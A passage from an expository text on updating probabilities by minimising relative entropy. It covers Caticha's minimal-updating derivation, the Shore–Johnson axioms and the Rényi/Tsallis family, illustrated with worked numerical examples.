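Without convexity this argument fails. Suppose someone with a fair-coin prior learns that the chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and treats only those two distributions as admissible. Both have a D of 0.082, so the rule can't choose between them. Caticha accepts this because he sees no reason why information should always lead to one posterior.

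A minimiser may not exist if the constraint set is not closed, as can happen with a strict inequality. Suppose the doctor learns that the expected score is greater than 2. A distribution with an expected score of 2.01 satisfies the constraint, but one with 2.001 is closer to her prior, and one with 2.0001 is closer still, so no distribution is closest. If she learns instead that the expected score is at least 2, the minimiser exists and is the posterior already found.

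D can also be infinite for every allowed distribution. A doctor who had given complete improvement a probability of zero could not accept an expected score of 2.5, because that average requires some chance of a 3. Ann has a similar problem if she learns that a cube's side is exactly half a unit, since a continuous prior gives every exact length a probability of zero. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) handles such cases by taking a limit of posteriors that are positive everywhere.

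With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no allowed distribution that minimizes D, even when the constraint is on an ordinary expected value. Let the outcomes be 1, 2, 3 and so on, with prior probabilities proportional to 1/k³. The expected value is about 1.37. To raise it to 2, one can move a little probability to a distant outcome, and the more distant the outcome, the less one has to move. As the outcome gets more distant, D falls towards zero, but it can't reach zero because only the prior has a D of zero and the prior violates the constraint. If f is bounded, the set of allowed distributions is closed and this can't happen.

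The minimiser can also be a limiting case of the exponential form that no finite λ produces. If the expected score must be exactly 3, all the probability has to go to complete improvement, and the relative entropy from the prior is log 5, or about 1.609. The exponential form approaches this distribution as λ goes to minus infinity.

### The Pythagorean identity

Let p be the exponential solution and r any other distribution with the same expected value F. Then

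D(r‖q) − D(r‖p) = Σ rᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) = −λF − log Z

The last step uses only the fact that r satisfies the constraint. The right-hand side is D(p‖q), so

D(r‖q) = D(r‖p) + D(p‖q)

D(r‖p) is positive unless r equals p, so every other allowed distribution is further from the prior than p is. This confirms, without calculus, that the exponential solution is the minimum.

Csiszár reads the identity as a version of Pythagoras' theorem, with D in the role of squared distance. The distributions that satisfy the constraint form a flat sheet, and the prior is a point off it. The posterior is the foot of the perpendicular from the prior to the sheet. The prior, the posterior and any third point r on the sheet form a right-angled triangle whose longest side runs from r to the prior. In the doctor's case, the distribution 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also has an expected score of 2. Its D from her prior is 0.107, the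 sum of its D from the posterior (0.037) and the posterior's D from the prior (0.070).

For convex sets in general, the left-hand side is at least as large as the right. The two sides are equal when the set is defined by finitely many expected-value constraints and the minimiser exists, but Csiszár constructed an infinite list of such constraints for which equality fails.

Relative entropy does not always share the property of ordinary geometry that every point on a perpendicular has the same foot. Updating the distribution halfway between the doctor's prior and her posterior to an expected score of 2 gives 0.342, 0.316 and 0.342, whereas her posterior is 0.339, 0.322 and 0.339. Csiszár warns against relying on intuition here.

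The identity explains why a common method in survey statistics works. Suppose a survey finds 40 per cent urban renters, 10 per cent urban owners, 20 per cent rural renters and 30 per cent rural owners, but the population is known to be 60 per cent urban and half renters. Statisticians rescale the urban and rural groups to the right totals, then the renters and owners, and repeat, since each correction disturbs the previous one. Each rescaling is a relative entropy update on one set of totals. By the identity, the final answer's relative entropy from the table falls at each step by exactly the relative entropy of the new table from the old one. The steps must therefore shrink towards zero. Csiszár proved that the tables, if finite, converge to the one with the right totals that is closest to the starting table, provided that some table with those totals has finite relative entropy from the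 starting table. In this example, the limit is 40 per cent urban renters, 20 per cent urban owners, 10 per cent rural renters and 30 per cent rural owners.

### The first prior

Updating by relative entropy gives a result that does not depend on the coordinates or on how finely one divides the outcomes, but it requires a prior. An earlier update can supply that prior, but the first prior must come from another source.

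Symmetry can help in choosing a prior if one knows which things to treat alike. Trésor and colleagues show that if an answer must not depend on the names of the components, the prior has to be uniform over them. In their example, a building has three floors, with four rooms on the first, three on the second and two on the third. Treating the rooms alike puts 4/9 of the people on the first floor, while treating the floors alike puts 1/3 there. One must still decide whether the rooms or the floors are the components.

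A symmetry argument may succeed without producing a probability distribution. For an unknown chance of success θ, Jaynes derived a prior proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which integrates to infinity. When the reference is a prior like this, the proof that D can't be negative no longer holds, and the integral that defines D may be undefined. Updating Jaynes's prior gives an ordinary distribution only once the data include at least one success and one failure.

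New information doesn't necessarily remove the effect of the prior either. Suppose Ann and Ben both learn that the expected area of a face is 1/2, and they update by the same rule. Ben expected that area already, so he keeps his probability of 0.111 for a side shorter than 1/3. Ann expected an area of 1/3, and her probability of a side that short falls from 0.333 to about 0.176.

Because the update has an exponential form, two people's disagreement disappears if one prior equals the other multiplied by a factor of the form exp(cf) and rescaled, since λ absorbs that factor. A colleague who starts with 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421 for the three outcomes is far more hopeful than the doctor, but the ratio of his prior to hers doubles with each point of score, so he reaches the same posterior as she does when he accepts an expected score of 2. Another colleague, who thinks partial improvement is rare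 and starts with 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, already has an expected score of 2, so the update leaves that prior unchanged.

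## The principle of minimal updating

The convenient properties of relative entropy are not enough to show that we should minimise it. Caticha argues for minimising it by starting from what an updating method should do, without considering what entropy measures. He set out the argument in 2003, revised it with Adom Giffin in 2006, and gave a shorter version in his 2021 review.

### Three demands on a general method

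Caticha first wants a single method of inference that applies to every subject. Such a method matters most when someone knows very little about a problem, and that person would not know how to choose among specialised methods. The details of each problem enter through the prior and the constraints. Similarly, mechanics applies one law of motion to all bodies, with different forces and starting positions.

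The second demand is respect for prior information. People worked to learn what they know, so they should keep it until new information makes it obsolete. The principle of minimal updating is therefore that beliefs should change only as far as new information requires, and not at all if there is none. Caticha compares this to inertia, since a body keeps its state of motion until a force acts on it.

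The third demand is that people can study a system apart from the rest of the world. A chemist has to assume that most of the universe makes no difference to what is in the flask. If the prior treats two systems as independent and new information concerns only one, including the other in the calculation should not affect the result.

The principle is a rule about which beliefs to leave unchanged. Caticha wrote in 2003 that there are "many ways to change but only one to remain the same". Two people who share a belief may reasonably revise it in different ways, but they will still agree if neither changes it. He thinks this makes the method more objective.

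The size of the update also depends on how much one trusts the information. Caticha judges reliability before updating, treating messages from unreliable sources as noise and those from reliable sources as constraints that the posterior must satisfy in full. Dominiak and colleagues allow for partial trust by mixing the prior with the full update in fixed proportions. If the doctor gives her prior a weight of one quarter when she hears that the patient is responding, her probabilities for no, partial and complete improvement become 0.125, 0.525 and 0.35.

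### Ranking the candidates

The next step, which comes from Skilling, is to rank all distributions by a number, S, and adopt the highest-ranked one that the constraint allows. Caticha thinks this explains why updating involves maximising something, and why that quantity is a single real number rather than, say, a vector. By his account, Shore and Johnson simply assumed that one should maximise a function, while Csiszár derived this from other axioms.

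Transitivity rules out cycles. If someone preferred distribution A to B, B to C and C to A, a constraint that allowed only those three would leave her with no best choice. A ranking also keeps her posteriors under different constraints consistent. If her posterior under a loose constraint also satisfies a tighter one, it is still the best of the distributions that remain, so she keeps it.

But to represent the ranking with real numbers, Skilling also needs it to compare every pair of distributions and satisfy some form of continuity. Without continuity, even a complete and transitive ranking may have no such representation. For example, one could rank distributions for a die by the probability of a six and break ties by the probability of a five, and no assignment of real numbers would reproduce that order.

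A more substantial assumption is that a constraint matters only through what it excludes. Suppose a doctor always adopts the midpoint of a reported range. She adopts 0.8 if told that the probability of a response is at least 0.6, and 0.8 again if told that it is between 0.7 and 0.9, but 0.85 if told that it is at least 0.7. No ranking of the probabilities can produce these answers, because 0.8 was the best choice between 0.6 and 1 and is still available between 0.7 and 1. Dominiak and colleagues rule out such cases with the axiom that if a loose constraint and a tight one lead to the same beliefs, every constraint in between must lead to them too. They show that a person who accepts the information and obeys this axiom behaves as if she were choosing from a ranking.

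The doctor who chooses the midpoint isn't obviously irrational, since she may be treating the ends of the range as a hint about where the speaker thinks the probability lies. A defender of ranking would say that this hint is extra information, which she should state as another constraint.

A ranking also does not show how much better the best distribution is than the next. Caticha addresses this by applying the rule a second time, to the allowed distributions themselves. Each gets a weight proportional to exp(−D), multiplied by a prior that is uniform when distance is measured by how easily one can tell neighbouring distributions apart. When no distribution stands out clearly, he recommends the weighted average as the more honest update. This is hard to reconcile with minimal updating. When the doctor learns that the patient is responding, she may adopt any probabilities of the form 0, t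 and 1 − t. Caticha's average gives partial improvement a probability of about 0.54, whereas conditionalisation gives 0.6. She has learned nothing about the ratio of partial to complete improvement, yet the average changes it, while the top-ranked distribution preserves it.

### Information about a separate region

Caticha finds S by eliminating the formulas that give a wrong answer in cases where people already know the right one. He uses two cases, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for independent systems.

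His first criterion is that information about one region of outcomes does not change the probabilities conditional on a separate region. The total probability of that separate region may still change, because all probabilities must sum to one.

Divide the outcomes into regions A and B, and suppose that the new information is about B and fixes the sum of aⱼpⱼ over its outcomes. To keep the totals out of the way, suppose that the probability of each region is fixed as well. Maximising S with a multiplier for each constraint gives

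∂S/∂pᵢ = λ for each outcome i in A

∂S/∂pⱼ = λ′ + μaⱼ for each outcome j in B

In principle, each derivative could depend on every prior and posterior probability. But if a derivative for A depended on a probability in B, changing the numbers aⱼ would change that probability and, through it, the probabilities in A. The criterion rules this out, so the derivatives for A can depend only on posterior probabilities in A.

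The same holds for every way of dividing the outcomes. With a die, putting the one and the two in region A shows that the derivative for the one doesn't depend on the probabilities of the three, four, five or six. Putting the one with the three shows that it doesn't depend on the probability of the two either, which leaves only p₁. Changing the prior inside B should not disturb A, so the only prior probability that can appear is q₁. The labels on the outcomes carry no information, so the derivative is the same function f for all of them:

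∂S/∂pᵢ = f(pᵢ, qᵢ), and hence S = Σ F(pᵢ, qᵢ)

An increasing function of this sum, such as its exponential, would also satisfy the criterion, but it ranks the distributions identically. In *Entropic Updating of Probability and Density Matrices*, Vanslette (2017) therefore applies the criteria directly to the derivative, which is all one needs to find the posterior.

The first criterion is stronger than this result. The squared distance Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² is also a sum of separate terms, but it does not preserve conditional probabilities. When a report raises the probability of a response from 0.5 to 0.8, minimising the squared distance splits the extra 0.3 equally between partial and complete improvement. Their probabilities become 0.45 and 0.35, so their ratio falls from 3:2 to 9:7. Dominiak and colleagues prove that, among smooth measures that are sums of separate convex terms, essentially the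 only ones that preserve these ratios are those in which each term is qᵢ times a function of pᵢ/qᵢ. Caticha's proof reaches the same family at the start of its second stage.

### Independent systems

The second criterion concerns two systems that the prior treats as independent, with priors q₁ and q₂ and joint prior q₁q₂. If separate information arrives about each system, they should stay independent. So if updating each system on its own would change q₁ to P₁ and q₂ to P₂, the joint posterior should be P₁P₂.

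Suppose first that information arrives only about system 1 and fixes its new distribution completely. This is one constraint for each outcome of system 1, so there is one multiplier λ₁ for each. Maximising S gives f(p, q₁q₂) = λ₁, where p is the joint posterior. The criterion requires p = P₁q₂, so

f(P₁q₂, q₁q₂) = λ₁

The right-hand side doesn't depend on system 2, so q₂ must cancel on the left whatever its value. Multiplying both arguments of f by the same number must therefore leave f unchanged. This means f depends only on their ratio, so f(p, q) = φ(p/q) for some function φ.

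Now let information fix the new distributions of both systems. There are multipliers η₁ for the outcomes of system 1 and η₂ for those of system 2, and the joint posterior must be P₁P₂. With y₁ = P₁/q₁ and y₂ = P₂/q₂, the condition for a maximum becomes

φ(y₁y₂) = η₁ + η₂

A function of a product must therefore equal a term for the first system plus a term for the second. Among smooth functions, only φ(y) = a log y + b behaves this way. Integrating f = a log(p/q) + b with respect to p gives

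F(p, q) = a·p log(p/q) + b′p + c

The constant c doesn't affect the ranking, and the term b′p doesn't either, because the probabilities always sum to one. Setting a = −1 makes the distribution with the highest S the most preferred and gives S = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is −D(p‖q).

The last step excludes measures such as D(q‖p), which can make independent quantities dependent without any basis in the prior or the new information. For example, suppose the prior treats two coins as fair and independent, and we learn separately that each has a 0.9 chance of heads. Minimising D(p‖q) keeps the coins independent and gives two tails a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Minimising D(q‖p) instead gives about 0.034, so each coin's result becomes evidence about the other's.

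Earlier derivations needed more premises. Vanslette counts five in the first derivations, then four, then three, before his own work reduced them to two. Caticha's 2003 derivation had a separate axiom that the choice of coordinates should not affect the ranking. In the 2021 version, this follows from the independence criterion.

Caticha says that the independence criterion is a default. If the prior treats two systems as independent and the new information includes nothing about a connection, one should keep treating them as independent, even though they may turn out to be connected. Critics have argued that a weaker version of the criterion allows other entropies.

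### Whether "minimal" has a meaning of its own

The principle calls for the smallest possible change, which depends on how change is measured. There are many ways to measure it, and the doctor's two possible responses to the report show that the choice matters.

| No, partial, complete | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes | D from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.48, 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.1368 | 0.1927 |
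| 0.2, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.1350 | 0.1951 |

The first row is the result of Jeffrey's rule and has the smaller relative entropy. The second has the smaller squared distance, and the two tie on absolute changes. Without a measure of change, the instruction to change as little as possible isn't enough to choose between the rows.

More than one measure of distance between prior and posterior agrees with conditionalisation. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) also tells people to choose the posterior nearest to the prior, but in a geometry where the squares of the coordinates are the probabilities. For ordinary evidence, this gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. In the doctor's case, the coordinates of her prior are the square roots of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Setting the first to zero and rescaling the others so that their squares sum to one gives the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4.

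People can also disagree about what the information requires. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) starts from the view that believing a statement means giving it a probability above some threshold. Someone who comes to believe the statement then has to raise its probability only to the threshold, and the paper proves that this changes the probabilities less than conditionalisation does, measured by the sum of absolute differences. With a threshold of 0.8, the doctor's probabilities change by 0.6 when she comes to believe that the patient is responding, against 1.0 if she becomes certain. Raising the probability to 0.8 by Jeffrey's rule also minimises D among the distributions that give a response exactly that probability, just as conditionalisation minimises D among those that give it probability 1.

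Caticha first specifies, in two criteria, which features of the prior to preserve, and then derives the measure of change from them. This avoids circularity because the argument does not assume a notion of the smallest change, but it makes the result depend on those criteria. Someone who wants to preserve different features may accept that beliefs should not change more than necessary and still reject relative entropy.

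### Which features to preserve

A prior has many features, and an update can't always preserve them all, so there can be more than one way to change it minimally. Before the report, the doctor thought partial improvement was one and a half times as likely as complete improvement, and its probability was 0.1 higher. Once the probability of a response changes, she can't keep both the ratio and the difference. Jeffrey's rule preserves the ratio, and minimising the squared distance preserves the difference.

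Dominiak and colleagues argue for keeping the ratio. Suppose the doctor can choose between a bet that pays £20 if the improvement is partial and one that pays £28 if it is complete. Both pay nothing if there is no improvement. Under her prior, the bets are worth £6 and £5.60 on average, so she prefers the first. Keeping the ratio makes them worth £9.60 and £8.96, and she still prefers the first. Keeping the difference makes them worth £9 and £9.80, so she switches. Switching would be strange, because the report was only about whether the patient would respond, and the bets pay the same if the patient doesn't. This is a good reason to preserve conditional probabilities when the information fixes the probability of an event.

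With other information, the case for protecting only conditional probabilities is weaker. Suppose the doctor learns that complete improvement is at least as likely as partial improvement. Minimising D(p‖q) gives each kind of improvement a probability of 0.247 and raises the probability of no improvement from 0.5 to 0.505. It's hard to see why a comparison between the two kinds of improvement should make improvement less likely. The first criterion allows this because it protects only probabilities conditional on a region, and a single outcome has probability 1 conditional on itself. Minimising D(q‖p) keeps the probability of no improvement at 0.5 and gives each kind of improvement 0.25. Dominiak and colleagues prove that, among the measures that agree with Jeffrey's rule, only D(q‖p) always keeps the probabilities of the other outcomes fixed when we learn that one event is at least some number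 of times as likely as another.

Caticha himself found a similar conflict in 2003. He considered how to update a prior in which two systems are dependent after learning that they are independent. This gives no information about either system on its own, so it seems natural to keep the probabilities for each and remove only the dependence. He showed that replacing the independence axiom with this requirement leads to D(q‖p).

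Suppose an engineer thinks that two machines tend to fail together. She gives probability 0.2 to both failing, 0.1 to only the first, 0.1 to only the second and 0.6 to neither, so each machine has a 0.3 chance of failing. She then learns that the failures are independent. Minimising D(p‖q) among distributions with independent failures lowers each machine's chance of failing to about 0.226, whereas minimising D(q‖p) leaves it at 0.3.

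Caticha called the two axioms "equally compelling" and concluded that no single method could satisfy both. He accepted that some features of the prior must take precedence over others, and chose to preserve independence because it had led to correct inferences across statistical physics and chemistry. That may be a good reason for a physicist to use D(p‖q), but minimal updating doesn't justify the choice, because each axiom preserves something that the evidence didn't address. The 2021 review presents relative entropy as the unique tool for updating, and its two criteria do not include the requirement for the machines.

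Preserving conditional probabilities can also create an abrupt jump in a probability density. Ann, the inspector who spreads her belief evenly over cubes with sides between 0 and 1, might learn that the probability of a side shorter than 1/2 is 0.8. Her density becomes 1.6 below 1/2 and 0.4 above it, so a tiny interval of lengths just below 1/2 is now four times as probable as an equal interval just above. Caticha doesn't consider this a problem, because if Ann has reason to think that the density is smooth, she should add this as a constraint, and the method can't be expected to supply information that she left out. The reply is fair, but it requires her to notice and state a feature of her beliefs that she may have thought the prior already expressed, whereas the method preserves ratios and independence without an added constraint.

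### A tool that needs no interpretation

Jaynes justified maximum entropy by taking H as a measure of uncertainty, which raises the question of why uncertainty should obey Shannon's grouping condition. Caticha avoids this question by treating entropy as a tool for updating. In his view, people "need not know what 'entropy' means", only how to use it, and do not have to interpret it as heat, disorder, missing information or anything else. A critic of the derivation would therefore have to object to a criterion or to the ranking. Doubting that D measures an amount of information is not enough, because the derivation never uses that idea.

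Caticha justifies the method by arguing that the other candidate entropies fail to meet the criteria. He doesn't claim that the surviving entropy gives demonstrably correct inferences. If a hidden mechanism makes the two coins tend to fall the same way, the probability of 0.01 for two tails is wrong, even though nobody misapplied the rule. The derivation supports a conditional claim: someone who accepts the prior, the constraint, the ranking and both criteria should adopt the posterior that minimises D. It gives no estimate of how close that posterior will be to the facts.

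Caticha (2014), in *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism*, accepts this because he takes a pragmatic view of truth. He describes "true" as a compliment people give an idea when they are fairly sure it works, and withdraw when it stops working. Better criteria may also replace the current ones. The method's ultimate justification is its success in experimental tests.

Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, rely more directly on experiment for part of their case for relative entropy. They replace the independence premise with a weaker one that applies only to systems known to be independent. The weaker premise leaves one number in the formula undetermined. They argue that this number must be the same for all systems, and then choose the value that gives relative entropy because statistical mechanics uses that value successfully.

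Success is strong evidence for a method only if failure would count against it. In the 2021 review, Caticha says that when an entropic inference goes wrong, the fault always lies in the choice of variables, priors or constraints, and he compares questioning the method to questioning arithmetic. But anyone who attributes every failure to these inputs should also attribute the successes partly to them. In his 2014 paper, he says instead that experiments test a theory as a whole, including its methods of inference, so those methods may have to change. On that view, the successes of statistical mechanics support relative entropy, but they count against a rival method only where it gives a less accurate prediction from the same prior and constraints.

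## Is relative entropy the only admissible measure?

Caticha derived relative entropy from a criterion that keeps independent systems independent unless the evidence connects them. In 1980 Shore and Johnson claimed that consistency alone was enough. They argued that two legitimate ways of solving a problem should give the same posterior, and that minimising relative entropy is the only method that always meets this requirement. Karbelkar and, in 1995, Jos Uffink objected that consistency permits a family of measures, and researchers were still debating this in 2026.

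### The Shore–Johnson axioms

Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list Shore and Johnson's axioms for discrete outcomes, along with a fifth that appeared only in later versions. The original four are:

- **Uniqueness.** The method gives one answer.
- **Invariance.** The answer doesn't depend on how one labels the outcomes or, for a continuous quantity, on the coordinates.
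- **Subset independence.** If information concerns separate groups of outcomes, one can update the probabilities conditional on each group, or the whole distribution at once, with the same result.
- **System independence.** If separate information arrives about independent systems, one can treat the systems separately or jointly, with the same result.

The later axiom is that, without any information, the answer is the uniform distribution, or the prior if there is one.

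Uniqueness, invariance and subset independence imply that the method maximises a sum Σ g(pᵢ), or an increasing function of such a sum. Caticha's first criterion led to the same kind of sum. This leaves system independence to determine g. According to *An overview of generalized entropic forms* (2021), Shore and Johnson concluded that only Shannon entropy satisfies all the axioms. For a non-uniform prior, the corresponding measure is relative entropy.

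Trésor and colleagues describe a later derivation, from 1990, in which Paris and Vencovská added requirements on the answers until only one method satisfied them all. In 1991 Csiszár showed how the choice of postulates affects the measure. One set of postulates leads to the f-divergences, in which each term is qᵢ times a function of pᵢ/qᵢ, another to a class that includes squared distance, and a third to relative entropy. The third set includes "transitivity", a condition on updating in stages. Csiszár also derived relative entropy a second way, using a condition on independent systems like Shore and Johnson's.

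### Two coins

Suppose a person gives equal probability to the four results of tossing two coins. She then learns from two separate reports, one about each coin, that each has a 0.7 chance of heads. The reports contain no information about a connection between the coins.

Write x for the probability of two heads. The reports then fix the probability of each mixed result at 0.7 − x and the probability of two tails at x − 0.4, so only x is left to choose. Minimising D(p‖q) gives x = 0.49, which is 0.7 × 0.7. Minimising Σp² instead means minimising

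x² + 2(0.7 − x)² + (x − 0.4)²

The derivative is 8x − 3.6, so x = 0.45.

| | Both heads | Only first heads | Only second heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising D(p‖q) | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Minimising Σp² | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The Σp² rule makes each coin evidence about the other. The first coin has a 0.64 chance of heads if the second lands heads, and a 0.83 chance if it lands tails. At the minimum of D, the logarithm of each joint probability is a term for the first coin plus a term for the second, so the joint probability is a product and the coins are independent. Under the Σp² rule, the joint probability itself is a sum, equal to 0.25 plus 0.1 for each head and minus 0.1 for each tail.

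The effect gets worse as the coins become more biased. If each has a 0.8 chance of heads, the same calculation would give two tails a probability of −0.05. Probabilities can't be negative, so the rule sets this one to zero, and the table becomes 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The person now rules out two tails, although neither report did. Minimising D gives that result a probability of 0.04.

### What consistency requires

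Shore and Johnson's proof would rule out the 0.45 table. According to Jizba and Korbel, the proof assumes that the joint posterior must be a product if the priors are independent and the constraints are separate. The axiom as stated requires only that treating independent systems separately or jointly give the same result, and Karbelkar and Uffink argued that many measures satisfy this requirement.

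Suppose the person knows that the coins are independent. That knowledge is a constraint, so she should consider only joint tables in which the coins' probabilities multiply. With a 0.7 chance of heads for each coin, there is only one such table, so the Σp² rule and relative entropy both select it. If she doesn't know that the coins are independent, the Σp² rule gives a 0.45 chance of two heads, but this doesn't contradict her separate answers, because each coin still has a 0.7 chance of heads.

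The same argument works for any two systems and for any measure that ranks distributions by Σ p(p/q)^η, where η is a fixed number. For a product distribution P₁P₂ and a product prior q₁q₂, this sum factorises:

Σ P₁P₂(P₁P₂/q₁q₂)^η = [Σ P₁(P₁/q₁)^η] · [Σ P₂(P₂/q₂)^η]

Information about each system restricts only that system's factor. Both factors are positive, so the best P₁ and the best P₂ together give the best product. The joint and separate calculations therefore agree for every value of η.

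Karbelkar showed that the whole family passes and conjectured that nothing else does. Caticha and Giffin proved the conjecture for measures whose terms have the form qΦ(p/q). They fixed the posterior of one system completely and required the answer for the other to be the same whatever that posterior was. With y = p/q, this forces

yΦ″(y) = ηΦ′(y) + κ

for some constants η and κ. If η is zero, Φ′ is a logarithm and the measure is relative entropy. Otherwise Φ′ is a power of y plus a constant. One can write the whole family as

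D_η(p‖q) = [Σ pᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ)^η − 1] / [η(η + 1)]

This approaches D(p‖q) as η goes to 0 and D(q‖p) as η goes to −1. With a uniform prior, η = 1 gives the Σp² rule.

Other values of η correspond to two well-known generalisations of Shannon entropy, named after Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis:

Rényi entropy = −(1/η) log Σ pᵢ^(1+η)

Tsallis entropy = (1 − Σ pᵢ^(1+η))/η

The Rényi and Tsallis entropies both approach H(p) as η goes to 0. Only the Rényi entropy is additive for independent systems, but for a given η each is an increasing function of the other, so they select the same distribution. Jizba and Korbel (2019) used this fact in *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* against Oikonomou and Bagci, who had argued that Rényi entropy violates subset independence because its formula isn't a sum of separate terms. The axioms concern which distribution the method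 selects, and taking the logarithm of a sum doesn't change the selection.

For the two coins, the sign of η determines which way the rule connects them:

| η | Both heads | One head, each way | Both tails | First heads if second heads | First heads if second tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | 0.504 | 0.196 | 0.104 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

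The exact wording of system independence also matters. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) states the weak version without restricting the search to product distributions. One infers the joint distribution, reads off the probabilities for each system, and should get the same answer as from treating that system alone. The two coins pass automatically because the reports fix the chance of heads for each, but other cases fail. Suppose three equally probable outcomes have scores 1, 2 and 3, and we learn that the expected score is 2.4. With η = ½, their probabilities become 0.1440, 0.3120 and 0.5440. If we include an unrelated coin in the calculation and learn that it has a 0.85 chance of heads, they become 0.1465, 0.3070 and 0.5465 instead. The differences are small, but a report about the coin should not change these probabilities at all. Korbel's wording therefore doesn't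 allow the whole family, although he presents it as doing so.

### One value for every system

Caticha and Giffin accept that consistency leaves η open, and try to fix it in two further steps. They first argue that η must depend on the system rather than the person, because people with the same prior and the same information should reach the same posterior. But suppose a system on Earth has one value of η and an independent system in a distant galaxy has another. A joint inference about both needs a single value, and it agrees with the separate inferences only if both systems have that value. Every system on Earth is independent of something far away, so all systems must share one value.

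Second, they appeal to experiment. Statistical mechanics uses η = 0 and succeeds for matter in or near thermal equilibrium, so a universal η must be zero everywhere.

The argument for a universal value assumes that a single ranking must cover every joint distribution. Someone could instead use different values for the two systems and never rank joint distributions by one formula. If they know that the systems are independent, they can multiply the two posteriors without a joint calculation. Caticha's aim of a single method for all subjects is reasonable, but someone can reject it without being inconsistent. The experimental step is also weaker without universality, because success near equilibrium is weak evidence about systems far from it.

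By 2021 Caticha had returned to the stronger premise that updating should preserve independence by default. He describes this as a feature he designs into the method and writes that it "is not a consistency requirement." He rejects Rényi and Tsallis entropies for updating because they do not preserve independence by default, though he accepts that they may have other uses.

### Systems with strong correlations

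In physics the dispute has mostly been about Tsallis entropy, which researchers use for systems with long-range interactions and for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common. In an exchange Korbel recounts, Pressé and colleagues argued in 2013 that nonadditive entropies such as Tsallis's build in biases that the data don't warrant, and they interpreted system independence as requiring a product. Tsallis replied in 2015 that this interpretation may not suit strongly correlated systems, and Pressé and colleagues defended it the same year. The product requirement, rather than additivity, excludes Tsallis entropy. It also excludes Rényi entropy, which is additive but gives the two coins exactly the same correlation.

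Jizba and Korbel defend the wider family by distinguishing having no information about an interaction from having information that there is no correlation. Shore and Johnson's proof treats the first as if it were the second. They argue that deriving Shannon entropy requires a further axiom, which they call strong system independence, under which any two disjoint subsystems can be described by independent distributions. In *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019), they restate the axioms for Shannon entropy in a generalised arithmetic and prove that the restated axioms allow the same family as Shore and Johnson's. This makes the two approaches parallel again, but only by relaxing the rule for combining entropies, which had singled out Shannon's formula.

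They also say when the stronger axiom should fail. If systems combine freely, the number of joint states is the product of the numbers of states of the parts, so it grows exponentially with the number of parts. In strongly correlated systems it can grow more slowly or faster. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, show that if independent constraints always lead to a product distribution, the effective number of configurations multiplies whenever systems combine, and so grows exponentially. They advise economists and ecologists to use the wider family where such growth is implausible.

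However, the growth of the number of states is itself information about the system. A person who knows which joint states are impossible can give them a prior probability of zero, and minimising D will keep them at zero. Using a different η makes more sense when she knows that correlations restrict the system but not which states they exclude. η then works as a parameter in a model of the system, and she needs evidence for its value.

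Jizba and Korbel give an example that is awkward for defenders of Shannon entropy. It concerns entanglement, a connection between quantum particles that no mixture of separate states can reproduce. The only information is the average, b, of one joint measurement on two particles, on a scale from −1 to 1. When b is between about 0.414 and 0.5, maximising Shannon entropy gives an entangled state, even though an unentangled state fits the same data. The quantum counterpart of the Σp² rule gives an unentangled state. So Shannon entropy can also imply a connection that the evidence doesn't require. But system independence concerns separate information about each system, and this measurement is on the pair. The example therefore supports a new requirement, that one should not infer entanglement when an unentangled state fits the data, and doesn't change the case of the two coins.

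Jizba and Korbel also cite the momenta of particles produced in proton collisions in support of other entropies. Korbel points out that the distributions obtained from Tsallis entropy also result from maximising Shannon entropy under a different constraint, on the tail. A good fit to the data can therefore support the distribution without showing which entropy or constraint produced it.

### Updating in stages

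Trésor and colleagues try to close the gap without assuming anything about independent systems. They work with counts as well as probabilities and add requirements one group at a time.

The requirements about floor totals and rooms in their building example lead to the f-divergences. Suppose that, according to one report, the first room on a floor holds twice as many people as the other two rooms together and, according to another, the floor holds between 7 and 12 people. If the total turns out to be 14, the inferred ratios between the rooms should stay the same. This further requirement narrows the f-divergences to the α-divergences, which are the same as the η family, with α = −η.

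Their last requirement, invariance under reweighting, extends the same idea to weighted totals. If occupants of different rooms pay different rents, the total rent for a floor doesn't determine how it divides among the rooms. A change in the total should therefore leave the inferred ratios between rooms unchanged. According to their theorem, this requirement rules out every remaining measure except relative entropy. They add that none of the Shore–Johnson axioms corresponds to this requirement, which in their view explains why those axioms could not exclude the Rényi family.

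Taken literally, though, the rent requirement conflicts with relative entropy. Suppose we expect one person in each of two rooms, with rents of 1 and 2 per person, and then learn that the total rent is 10 rather than 3. For counts, the usual form of relative entropy is Σ [p log(p/q) − p + q]. Minimising it puts two people in the cheap room and four in the expensive one, so the ratio changes from 1:1 to 1:2. Minimising Σp²/q, which belongs to the α-divergences, satisfies the requirement because it gives a ratio of 1:2 for any total rent.

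The step in their proof that singles out relative entropy relies on a different property. After someone updates on certain expected values, her posterior, used as the new prior, must rank the distributions with those expected values in the same order as the old prior did. Relative entropy has this property because, by the Pythagorean identity, D(r‖q) and D(r‖p) differ by the same amount for every such distribution r, where q is the old prior and p is the posterior. She can therefore learn expected values in stages, keeping the earlier constraints in force, and reach the same posterior as if she had learned them all at once. This is Csiszár's transitivity, which Trésor and colleagues say their last requirement implies.

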